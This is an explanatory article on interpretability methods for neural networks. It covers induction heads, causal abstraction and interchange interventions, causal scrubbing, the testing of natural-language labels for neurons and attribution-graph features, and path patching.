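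To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the individual tokens on which the restricted model did worse. These were often repeats of earlier words, such as "Newport", including some that induction would not predict. They proposed that head 1.5 also does "parroting". Whatever the current token is, the head attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur and raises their predicted probability. Adding the routes needed for parroting brought the joint score to 73.5%. So the head copies tokens both with and without a match, and the term "induction head" covers only part of what it does.

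### Larger models

None of the later studies below scored the same three claims in a larger model, so there is no figure to compare with the 35%. But several of them suggest that a single pair of heads would explain less in a larger model.

Even small models can use more than one pair of previous-token and induction heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model to label images from examples in its input. Three previous-token heads fed several induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing. Accuracy was about 98% when the researchers switched off every second-layer head except the strongest, and also when they switched off only the strongest, because the weaker heads together made up for it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Copying may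 be spread across even more heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in order from the lowest copying score to the highest. Copying ability fell almost linearly from the start, whereas it would have stayed high until near the end if only a few specialised heads did the copying.

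Larger models also copy units other than tokens. In four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, Bau Lab identified whole-word heads ("concept induction heads") that attend to the end of a multi-token word. Disabling these heads damaged translation but not verbatim copying. Disabling the token-level heads ruined the models' ability to copy nonsense but left translation largely intact, although this result was less clear in one of the four models. With 32 token-level heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied word for word. An account based only on matching tokens does not explain how models copy whole words.

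MLP layers, which the two-layer experiments excluded by design, matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in eight small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head had an effect on in-context copying comparable to or larger than that of removing the head. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP changed the score by 2.16, while removing the head changed it by 1.41. Copying in these models therefore depends on more than the attention heads in the story, but the MLP may not do any matching or copying itself, since removing a whole MLP layer disrupts much else.

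The textbook mechanism does form in at least one model. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes a synthetic task that requires only matching and copying. A two-layer model trained on it develops previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, while one-layer models fail at the task. The extra routes in Redwood Research's model may therefore come from training on natural text, where longer matches and likely repetitions are also useful, but confirming this would require a direct comparison.

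Introductory accounts still mostly give the simple version. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents induction heads as an early case of tracing a complex capability to a specific algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) acknowledges that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, but describes the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a two-layer model. They are sufficient in the sense that such heads can carry out induction, but the simple mechanism does not account for what trained induction heads contribute on ordinary text.

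## How does causal abstraction test an account by predicting changed outputs?

Causal abstraction tests an account by overwriting an activation and checking whether the output changes to the value that the account predicts. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should not hurt the model's performance if the account is right. The refined hypotheses about induction heads scored well on it without any check on whether the heads match and copy. To predict a changed output, a researcher has to specify what a component computes and what later components do with the result.

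According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains, where a few large-scale variables represent many small ones. Neural networks suit it better because a researcher can measure and set every small variable exactly.

### Two models and a translation

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. The account supplies a second, much smaller one, the high-level model. The mapping between them has two parts. It gives each high-level variable its own set of activations, with no overlaps, and ignores the activations left over. It also translates the values of those activations into a value of the variable. (The mapping in causal scrubbing pairs nodes but does not translate values.)

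The high-level model H is a causal abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that the mapping covers,

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

L_i is the network with the intervention in place, and Solve gives the resulting value of every variable. τ translates the network's values into high-level ones, and ω translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result (left) must give the same values as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the high-level model (right).

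Writing out by hand which high-level value each activation represents is rarely practical, because an activation may consist of hundreds of numbers. In an interchange intervention, the researcher instead patches an activation from a source input into a run on a base input, then makes the same swap in the high-level model, whose output is the prediction. This treats the source activation as representing whatever value the high-level variable has on the source input. Geiger and colleagues point out that two inputs might produce the same activation but different high-level values, in which case the account is false under that mapping. The method tests only activations that some input produces.

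### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. According to the account, the network first computes S = X + Y, stores S in a particular activation, and then adds Z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If a researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces that activation with its value from the source input, the account predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12.

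Causal scrubbing would take the replacement only from inputs where X + Y is also 3, such as (2, 1, 7), and expect the output to stay at 6. Here is what the two kinds of swap would show in four networks that all add correctly but use the activation differently:

| What the activation really holds | Output after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap from (4, 5, 9) | Output after swap from (2, 1, 7) |
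|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y, as the account predicts | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| X | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The swap from (4, 5, 6) does not reveal that a network stores Y + Z, because 11 + 1 is also 12. A source with a different third number does reveal it, so a researcher needs to try many swaps. The swap that causal scrubbing permits reveals it immediately, but cannot detect an idle activation, because swapping an idle activation has no effect and the account also predicts no effect.

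The full causal scrubbing procedure would probably also detect the idle activation, though less directly. If the activation does nothing, the network must be computing X + Y somewhere that the account leaves out. Causal scrubbing runs the omitted parts on a random input, so the sum would be wrong. An interchange intervention on S alone leaves those parts running on the base input, so it tests whether the activation has the predicted effect but gives much less evidence about whether the rest of the network matters.

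The two tests also differ in how much of the account they use. Suppose someone claims that the network multiplies S by Z. The permitted swaps for S would stay the same, since they depend only on which inputs share a value of X + Y. In the interchange test, the predicted output would be 9 × 3 = 27, but the network would output 12.

### The share of swaps predicted correctly

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the high-level model's. If the base and the source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary accuracy, and all four networks above would score 100%. The score therefore depends on which swaps the researcher samples. Swapping an idle activation can also produce matching outputs by chance. If X, Y and Z are random digits from 0 to 9, an idle activation scores 6.7%, which is how often two inputs have the same X + Y. With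 a true-or-false output, it can score about 50%.

In a small enough case, a researcher can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. It outputs "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The high-level model checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If only the first pair matches, the output is "false", but replacing the second check's result with one from an input whose second pair matches should change the output to "true". There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping each check alone, and 531,441 for swapping both checks from separate sources. The high-level model predicted the output correctly in every case, as expected, because the researchers had chosen the network's weights to implement it. For a network that learned the task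 from examples, they first had to find a suitable rotation of its activations.

Requiring an exact match is too strict when outputs are numbers, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two results, what probability to give each intervention, and how to summarise the distances. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which the researcher scores a match as 1 and anything else as 0, then takes the average.

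They illustrate this with a network that adds whole numbers and a high-level model that adds only multiples of ten. Suppose the translation rounds down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 25, the network gives 42, which translates to 40, while the high-level model gives 10 + 20 = 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. The largest error, which an earlier definition uses, is 10, and the share of exact matches is 55%. Since all three figures describe the same network and account, a report of how good an approximation is means little unless it states which summary it uses.

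### An early test on entailment

Researchers first used interchange interventions on language models before causal scrubbing was introduced. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, for example, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used them to study how models judge whether one sentence entails another. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of entailment, so not holding plants entails not holding flowers.

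Researchers wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, 1,202 of them with "not". A few lines of code can solve all of them by finding the relation between the two words, storing it in a variable, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". The researchers wanted to know whether BERT, a transformer from 2018, had learned to do the same.

After training on a standard entailment dataset, BERT was right on 94.4% of the pairs without "not" but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, so it was evidently ignoring the word. The researchers then trained it further on some of the negated pairs and tested it on pairs with different word substitutions, where it scored 90.0%.

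That score could not settle the question, because three other models also passed the test, scoring between 93.5% and 96.2%, and one of them was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Only BERT kept its accuracy on the original dataset. The researchers regarded good performance on new words as weak evidence about what happens inside a model. They also trained classifiers to read the word relation from BERT's activations. The results were consistent with the algorithm, but a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

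If an activation stores the word relation, replacing it with the activation from a pair with the opposite relation should reverse BERT's answer, whether or not the sentence contains "not". After such replacements, BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts on large subsets of the examples, but not all, hence "partially embed" in the paper's title. This is better evidence for the algorithm than the test scores were, but it does not show how BERT handles the remaining examples.

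### How far do the two methods differ?

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both overwrite activations with values from other inputs, but they are different tests. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared them in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, along with a third approach that Jenner had proposed, locally consistent abstractions.

To test for a locally consistent abstraction, the researcher checks one step of the computation at a time. Running a step in the network and translating the result should give the same answer as translating the step's inputs and running the step in the high-level model. In the example with three numbers, the researcher would translate the activation into a value of S, add Z, and compare the sum with the network's output, then check in the same way that S comes from X and Y. This requires an explicit translation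 of values, which the researcher can learn from data. The account passes if any translation makes the results agree at every step.

The three tests disagree about some accounts:

| Account | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Locally consistent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every component stores everything it receives | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The account is wrong on individual inputs, but the errors cancel on average | Can accept | Rejects | Rejects |
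| The account includes invented steps that do not affect the output | Can accept | Can accept | Rejects |
| The network averages two identical circuits, and the account names one | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts |

The first account permits no swaps, so causal scrubbing cannot test it. The other two methods also compare the high-level model's output with the network's, and a model that only stores its inputs produces the wrong output.

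Invented steps can pass the first two tests because both check only the final output. A perfect interchange score therefore does not prove that the high-level model is a true causal abstraction, which also requires the intermediate values to agree. However, Geiger's group showed earlier that a perfect score is enough when the high-level model has only one intermediate variable.

The averaged circuits are harder to judge. Suppose the network computes X + Y twice, averages the copies, and adds Z. Swapping one copy from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives (9 + 3) / 2 + 3 = 9, but the account predicts 12, so it fails the interchange test. Without a swap, though, the copies agree on every input, and each step of the account is correct. Whether the account should pass depends on whether it was meant to include everything that contributes to the output or only to describe one real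 mechanism.

Small errors also add up differently across the three tests. Jenner and colleagues imagine a network that simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, using 64-bit numbers, and an otherwise identical account that uses 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the account's error on the local test is small. Over a long simulation, the rounding errors grow until the account's final positions are unrelated to the network's, and it fails the other two tests completely.

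### Which test is strictest?

Jenner and colleagues found only a partial ranking of the methods. Any account that is a full causal abstraction also passes the interchange test and the local test. For every other pair of methods, they thought that each accepts some accounts the other rejects, but they had not written down an example for every pair.

Early interchange tests were weaker because they changed only one high-level variable at a time. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a network in which five components each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the majority vote decides the output. A false account claims that two components check only the lower limit, two check only the upper limit, one checks both, and the output is "true" if at least four agree. This account correctly predicts the output whenever a single component is swapped, but it can fail when two are swapped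 at once. With 7 as the base and 1 as the source, swapping both of the supposed lower-limit components leaves three votes to two for "true" in the network, while the account predicts "false". Later versions of the method allow such joint swaps.

An account that passes full causal abstraction can still fail causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing uses separate copies of the input, so one component can pass different values to different later components. This can create mixtures of inputs that the interchange test cannot. Jenner and colleagues call this the one way in which causal scrubbing is stricter than the other methods. In a comment, a reader who uses causal scrubbing argued that the copies make it more expressive rather than stricter, because they let a researcher state claims such as "this head matters only to that later head". The reader also did not consider the restriction to harmless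 swaps essential to causal scrubbing, and thought the comparison had underplayed the importance of specifying which swaps a researcher should make, as causal scrubbing does. The reply was mostly in agreement. Causal abstraction leaves the choice of swaps to the researcher, which makes it more flexible but makes its scores harder to compare.

An interchange intervention also avoids the exponential worst-case running time of causal scrubbing, because it takes about as long as a normal run. But the number of possible joint swaps grows exponentially, so researchers test only a sample of them. Jenner and colleagues were not sure how much less strict sampling makes the test.

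Causal scrubbing fits the general theory of Geiger and colleagues only in a limited sense. Because causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model, Geiger and colleagues could not use the researcher's own model as the abstraction. They used one with three variables instead: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether scrubbing has taken place. In the example with three numbers, S would disappear from the abstraction and serve only to select the swaps. Their version of the algorithm also draws a separate random input for every unimportant connection, whereas Redwood Research by default draws one for all the unimportant connections that feed the same component. It scores matching outputs, whereas Redwood Research compares average losses. An account that treats two heads as unimportant when they cancel each other out could pass under Redwood Research's default and fail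 in this version.

Jenner and colleagues expected the methods to give similar results in practice, but they used constructed examples and reported no experiment comparing all three on the same trained network. Jenner also doubted that researchers should always use the strictest test, since a stricter test may require an explanation to include more of the network, and nobody had shown how much better explanations that pass it hold up on unfamiliar inputs. He was unsure what it means for a component to be "important for the output" when the goal is to explain behaviour on a particular set of inputs. For example, a second copy of a circuit makes a difference when someone intervenes on the first, but no such intervention occurs when the network runs normally.

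## How does a written label become a function that can be checked on any input?

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both require the value of every high-level variable on every input. In the toy examples, these values were easy to determine because "the first number exceeds 3" is either true or false of any three numbers. Circuit accounts mostly contain looser phrases, such as "detects names". To turn such a phrase into a function, a researcher has to decide which inputs it covers, whether its value is yes-or-no or a matter of degree, and who or what settles the doubtful cases.

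### Two readings of "detects names"

Suppose that, according to an account, a component detects whether a sentence begins with a name. "Name" could mean a person's name, or it could mean any proper name, including those of cities and companies. Take the sentences "Mary was late", "London was foggy" and "Lunch was late". Causal scrubbing permits a swap between two of them if the label has the same value on both:

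| Swap between | If "name" means a person's name | If "name" means any proper name |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and London | Forbidden | Permitted |
| London and Lunch | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Mary and Lunch | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A component that responds only to people's names would pass the test under the first reading and probably fail it under the second, even though the written account is the same in both cases.

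Neither reading determines how to label "Jordan", which is a first name, a surname and a country. A researcher could give it a value of 0.6 instead of yes or no. But causal scrubbing requires exact matches, so the researcher would have to sort the scores into bands. For an interchange intervention, the researcher would also have to specify what later steps in the high-level model do with a 0.6.

A fixed list of names would decide such cases the same way every time, but it would miss rare names and might count "Will" in "Will it rain?" as a name. A human judge can use context but is slow. A language model is fast and can also use context, but its mistakes become part of the function being tested.

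### Scoring labels on neurons

An early large-scale check of written labels used all three kinds of judge. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the labels that GPT-4 itself had scored highly and treated each as a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" became a set containing "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003". They read "between" as including both ends, although the English phrase could also exclude them.

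GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that belong to each set and wrote sentences around them. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 classified that text as inside or outside the set. When they checked its output by hand, over 95% of the sentences were valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, so they used a program for labels about spelling. They left out ambiguous sentences, so the scores cover only the clearer cases.

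On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the inputs their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the inputs on which the neurons were active. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Randomly chosen neurons scored zero, so the labels carried some information. The test was rather strict because it counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4's labels were meant to describe what activates a neuron most strongly.

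GPT-4's own scores did not reveal these errors because they were based on ten texts per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that has the label "2000 and 2001" but responds only to "2000". If one text in a thousand mentions "2001", a sample of five random texts will include it about 0.5% of the time. Sampling from the inputs that the label covers reveals the error immediately.

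The second test used interchange interventions. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron labelled "years" carries the year, then replacing its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues ran such tests on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. For most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring labels had no more effect than random neurons. Neurons labelled as numerical did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer.

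But the two tests use different functions. In the first, "years" is either yes or no, while in the second it is a particular year. Under the yes-or-no reading, 2000 and 2023 have the same value, so swapping them should change nothing. A neuron that responds only to whether some year is present would pass the first test and fail the second, even if its label were correct. The poor intervention results are still a good reason not to use these labels to decide which neurons to edit, but they are weaker evidence that the labels misdescribe what the neurons detect.

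More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". One example, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Others had the form "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which might or might not include question marks. Huang and colleagues concluded that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

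### The cheese in the maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) started from a label that is easier to make exact. They studied a network that guides an agent through mazes towards a piece of cheese. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and picked out 11 channels that seemed to track the cheese.

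They took "track the cheese" to mean that the 11 channels depend only on the cheese's position in the image, though it could also have meant, for example, that they depend on the distance from the agent to the cheese. Under their reading, a researcher can replace these channels' activations with those from any other maze that has cheese in the same place, even if the walls are very different, and the agent should behave as before.

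They tested this in 200 mazes at the "decision square", where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top-right corner. Activations from mazes with cheese in the same place changed the agent's most likely move in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for activations from mazes with cheese elsewhere. The cheese's position evidently matters a lot, but under the strict reading the 11% should be close to zero.

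As a control, they also swapped 11 other channels, chosen at random, and measured the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves across all open squares in 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 "cheese-tracking" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the label implies, matching the cheese's position reduced the disruption for the cheese-tracking channels but not for the random ones. But 70% of the disruption remained, and it was still larger than for the random channels. Mini and colleagues called these results somewhat weaker than expected. They suggested that they might have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, and noted that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones. These results suggest that the channels affect behaviour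 partly through the cheese's position and partly through something the label leaves out.

The cheese's exact position may also be too fine-grained a value for the function to return. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese during a run, which often made the agent ignore the cheese. The same subtraction worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. A function that returned the same value for neighbouring squares would allow more swaps, perhaps with little extra disruption.

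### Labelled groups in attribution graphs

The eleven channels shared one label, but Anthropic's attribution graphs, from 2025, contain many, and people write most of them by hand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a second network to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLP layers. Its units, called features, are each active on only a small share of inputs and usually have a clearer meaning than neurons. The graph shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output for a single prompt. A researcher removes the least important parts, labels the remaining features after looking at texts that activate them, and groups similar ones.

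These labels apply to one prompt, not to all inputs. In one graph, the researchers grouped three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered was that the word starts with "D". A group for Michael Jordan included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. "Michael Jordan" may be a fine description of that feature's role in this prompt, but it would be a poor description of when the feature is active across all text.

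Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their graph has one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" through "say a capital". They fixed the labels and groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and had little effect on "Texas". When they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

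This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step on this prompt, and that the "Texas" group carries the state's identity. It does not test the features in that group individually, or check whether they are active on all texts about Texas or only on those texts. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse, because they usually change whole groups, check the direction of the effect, and report the layer where it is largest. The swap is also looser than an interchange intervention, because Lindsey and colleagues push the suppressed features to a negative multiple of their normal value and sometimes inject the new ones at extra strength, so the resulting activations may not match those on any real input.

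### Labels written by rules and by language models

Two more recent projects automate the labelling, one with fixed rules and one with a language model. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025; revised June 2026) uses fixed rules, based on each feature's activation on a few extra prompts about the same concepts. For example, a feature gets the label "Texas" if it is most active on "Texas" in at least 80% of these prompts and no other word ever takes its place. Another feature seemed to respond to the word "is" on the original prompt, but on the extra prompts it was most active on "the" just before "capital", so its label became "say capital". Anyone can trace a label to the threshold that produced it, but the researchers did not measure how sensitive their results are to the thresholds.

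They ran swaps like the Texas-to-California one in the model Gemma-2-2B for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. The swap produced the intended capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features matched in number and layer. It also worked better than random features for book authors (77.8% against 0%), company founders (41.7% against 7.6%) and painters (18.9% against 1.1%).

In three of the four domains, the random features used as controls suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they hardly ever produced the intended new answer. A test that measured only the fall in the original answer would have scored the random groups above the labelled ones in those domains.

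For every pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, searched for a strength that worked, and kept the best result. They did the same for the random features. Even the 72.8% therefore doesn't score each label separately. If the winning combination activates "say Sacramento", the answer "Sacramento" is little evidence that the "California" label is right.

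Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, leave the judgment to a language model, GPT-5 mini. It describes each feature from five texts that activate the feature and the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing this group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activation made that answer more likely. These interventions show that the group helps the model being studied answer the question, but a swap to another state would be a stronger test of whether the group carries the state's identity.

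Patel and colleagues also tested descriptions on new inputs. A language model was given a group's description and ten texts, and had to pick the five that activate a feature in the group. It scored about 82% both for groups made by people and for groups made by the program, compared with 50% by chance. Because a language model wrote the descriptions in both cases, this result compares the groupings, not human and automatic labels. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found.

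Some of the ambiguity arises because a label can describe either what activates a group or what the group does to the output. "Texas" and "say Texas", for example, are different functions and need separate tests. *ADAG* (2026), another automatic method, describes what activates a group and how it affects the output separately before a language model summarises the descriptions.

### Properties that always occur together

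All these methods rely on a sample of inputs, so they cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in that sample. If every proper name in a dataset belongs to a person, "detects proper names" and "detects people's names" give the same test, and more trials on the same data will not show which label is right.

Nearly perfect overlap between two properties is almost as much of a problem as perfect overlap. Suppose a component tracks one yes-or-no property, its label describes another, and the two disagree on 1% of the inputs in each of the label's two groups. If a researcher swaps activations between random pairs of inputs that the label treats as equivalent, the property the component actually tracks will differ in only about 2% of pairs (2 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the wrong label would lower most scores very little.

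The maze network is an example of how new inputs can help. During training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top-right corner, so heading for the cheese looked much the same as heading for the corner, and training mazes alone could not have revealed the difference. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere and a decision square where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes and often went towards the corner in the rest.

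Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on every one, which gives the feature's complete function on this task. Some labels they had written after reading ordinary texts turned out to be wrong. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed it, but it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Those sums all end in 5, so the texts that activate the feature fit both labels. The labels differ on sums such as 17 + 28, where only the first applies. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, in either order.

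Ameisen and colleagues expected worse mistakes with subjects such as refusals, where a model may have dozens of features for slightly different reasons to decline a request. Nobody can list every request in a grid, so a researcher has to guess which alternative labels are plausible and write inputs that distinguish them.

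## Which parts of the network does the account refer to?

After defining a label's value on every input, a researcher still has to decide which activations carry that value. Circuit accounts often name only a head or a layer. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small copy the name "Mary" after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The claim "this head passes the name to the output" could refer to everything such a head does, only its output at one token, or only one of the many routes from the head to the logits.

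### Six readings of one sentence

A researcher can test each reading with a second prompt that has "Anna" in place of "Mary". The researcher runs the model on the Mary prompt, carries part of the computation over from the Anna prompt, and checks whether "Anna" gains on "Mary" in the output. The readings differ in which part to carry over:

| What the sentence refers to | What comes from the Anna prompt | What would refute it |
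|---|---|---|
| The whole head | The head's output at every position | "Anna" gains little |
| The head at one position | Its output at the last token, "to" | "Anna" gains only if the output at other positions changes too |
| One connection, from the head straight to the logits | Its output, but only where it enters the final sum | "Anna" gains only if later layers also receive the new output |
| One complete path, from the name's token through the head to the logits | The name's own vector, along this path only | "Anna" gains little, because the head gets the name from an earlier layer's output |
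| The head's value input | The vectors from which the head computes its values | "Anna" gains only if the queries or keys change too |
| One direction in the head's output | The output's component along that direction | "Anna" gains only if the rest of the output changes too |

Suppose the head writes the name into the residual stream and a later head copies it from there to the output. The claim about the whole head passes its test and the claim about the direct connection fails, though the English sentence could mean either claim. The reverse can also happen. Mueller and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that removing one head sometimes causes others to compensate. Swapping the whole head may then have little effect even if its direct contribution is large. If the researcher changes only the direct connection, later heads still receive the original output and do not compensate.

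A claim about one position also needs a rule for finding that position on other prompts. "The last token" works for these sentences, but in a multiple-choice question the token with the right answer changes position with the length of the question, so the researcher has to specify the position by its role.

### Path patching

Testing a connection or a path requires changing one route while leaving the others alone. Wang and colleagues did this for pairs of heads by changing what one head contributed to another's query, key or value input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the technique, called path patching, to any set of routes from input to output.

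Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total. For an input x, the final output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input appears four times because there are four paths: through both layers, through f₁ alone, through f₀ alone, and through neither. Suppose a researcher claims that f₁ does not use what f₀ computes, so that the path through both layers is unimportant. The test has five steps:

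1. Draw a reference input r and a counterfactual input c.
2. Give c to every path that the hypothesis treats as unimportant, and r to the rest. Here the output becomes f₁(f₀(c) + r) + f₀(r) + r.
3. Measure how far this is from the network's normal output on r.
4. Average over many pairs of inputs. The result, called the average unexplained effect, is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right.
5. Divide by the average change when every path receives c, and subtract the result from one. This gives the proportion explained.

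As an invented example, let f₀ double its input and f₁ multiply its input by ten, with r = 1 and c = 3. The normal output is 33 on r and 99 on c, a difference of 66. Using c only on the path through both layers changes the output from 33 to 73. The hypothesis leaves this change of 40 unexplained, so it explains only 39% of the difference. Swapping f₀'s output everywhere would give 77, a change of 44. Nearly all of f₀'s effect therefore goes through f₁, which a test of f₀ as a whole could not have revealed.

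In path patching, all the paths treated as unimportant receive the same c, so their effects can cancel, like those of the two opposing heads in causal scrubbing. A hypothesis is therefore a claim about the set of paths as a whole, and individual paths in the set may still matter.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the method on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N runs from 0 to 100. GPT-2 small tends to continue with a somewhat larger number and favours round ones. To find which of its 144 heads use N, they took each head in turn, treated all paths through it as unimportant, left everything else on the original prompt, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They then added heads to the hypothesis in order of effect. The hypothesis that every head except 9.1 and 8.8 is unimportant scored 72.8%, and the hypothesis with eight important heads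 scored 98.0%.

These scores concern *which* number is in the prompt, because both prompts in each pair contained one. A head that only detects that some number is present would count as unimportant. The researchers suspected that heads 5.6 and 6.1 were like this, and compared two interventions. One gave the head its activation from a prompt with a different number. The other took the activation from a run in which they had added noise to the number, so that it might no longer look like a number at all:

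| Head | Chance that the model continues with a number, after a different number | After a noisy number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changed | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| 6.1 | 88.3% | 83.9% |

The claim "Head 5.6 uses the number" may therefore be true if it means that the head detects that a number is present, but false if it means that the head passes on the number's value. For heads 9.1 and 8.8, the evidence supports only a claim about location and doesn't establish whether they favour larger numbers, round numbers, or both.

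### Splitting a component exactly

Path patching as described so far treats a head's output at a given position as a single item. To make a claim about part of it, a researcher can rewrite the activation a on input x as

a(x) = p(x) + [a(x) − p(x)],

where p(x) is what the account predicts and the term in brackets is the remainder. The two terms add up to the original activation even if the prediction is poor, so the rewritten network gives exactly the same outputs as before. The researcher then keeps the prediction and takes the remainder from another input. If only the predicted part matters, this should do no harm.

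Suppose a head's output is (5, 2) and the account predicts (4, 0), leaving a remainder of (1, 2). The test replaces this remainder with the one from another input, say (−1, 1), which gives an activation of (4, 0) + (−1, 1) = (3, 1). If the model behaves the same with the replaced activation as with the original across many inputs, the account has captured what matters about the head, even though its prediction was not very accurate. If the account makes the weakest possible prediction, zero on every input, the remainder is the whole activation and the test becomes the ordinary one of whether the head matters at all.

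Redwood Research used splits like this for the bracket classifier and for the current-token heads in its induction experiment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list other uses, such as dividing an activation into its average and its deviation from the average, or into its projection onto some chosen directions and everything else. The average is unimportant by definition, because it is a constant and replacing it with itself changes nothing.

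The result also depends on how the researcher handles the remainder. If the researcher splits it into two identical halves and takes the values of each from a different input, the errors partly average out and the variance of the noise falls by half. The network may then perform well enough to make the account seem more accurate than it is.

### Learning which directions hold a variable

A projection is useful only if the researcher knows which directions to project onto. Geiger and colleagues had to find a suitable rotation of the activations before their trained shape-matching network fitted its high-level model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns these directions from data.

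*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this kind of swap with two-digit addition. Its high-level model has a variable for the carried one. The variable is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. To look for this variable in an activation, DAS starts with a few random directions at right angles to one another, which together define a subspace. It replaces the base activation's components along these directions with those of the source activation, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the high-level model's prediction. It then adjusts the directions to make the two agree more often. After training, the researcher measures the agreement on new pairs of inputs.

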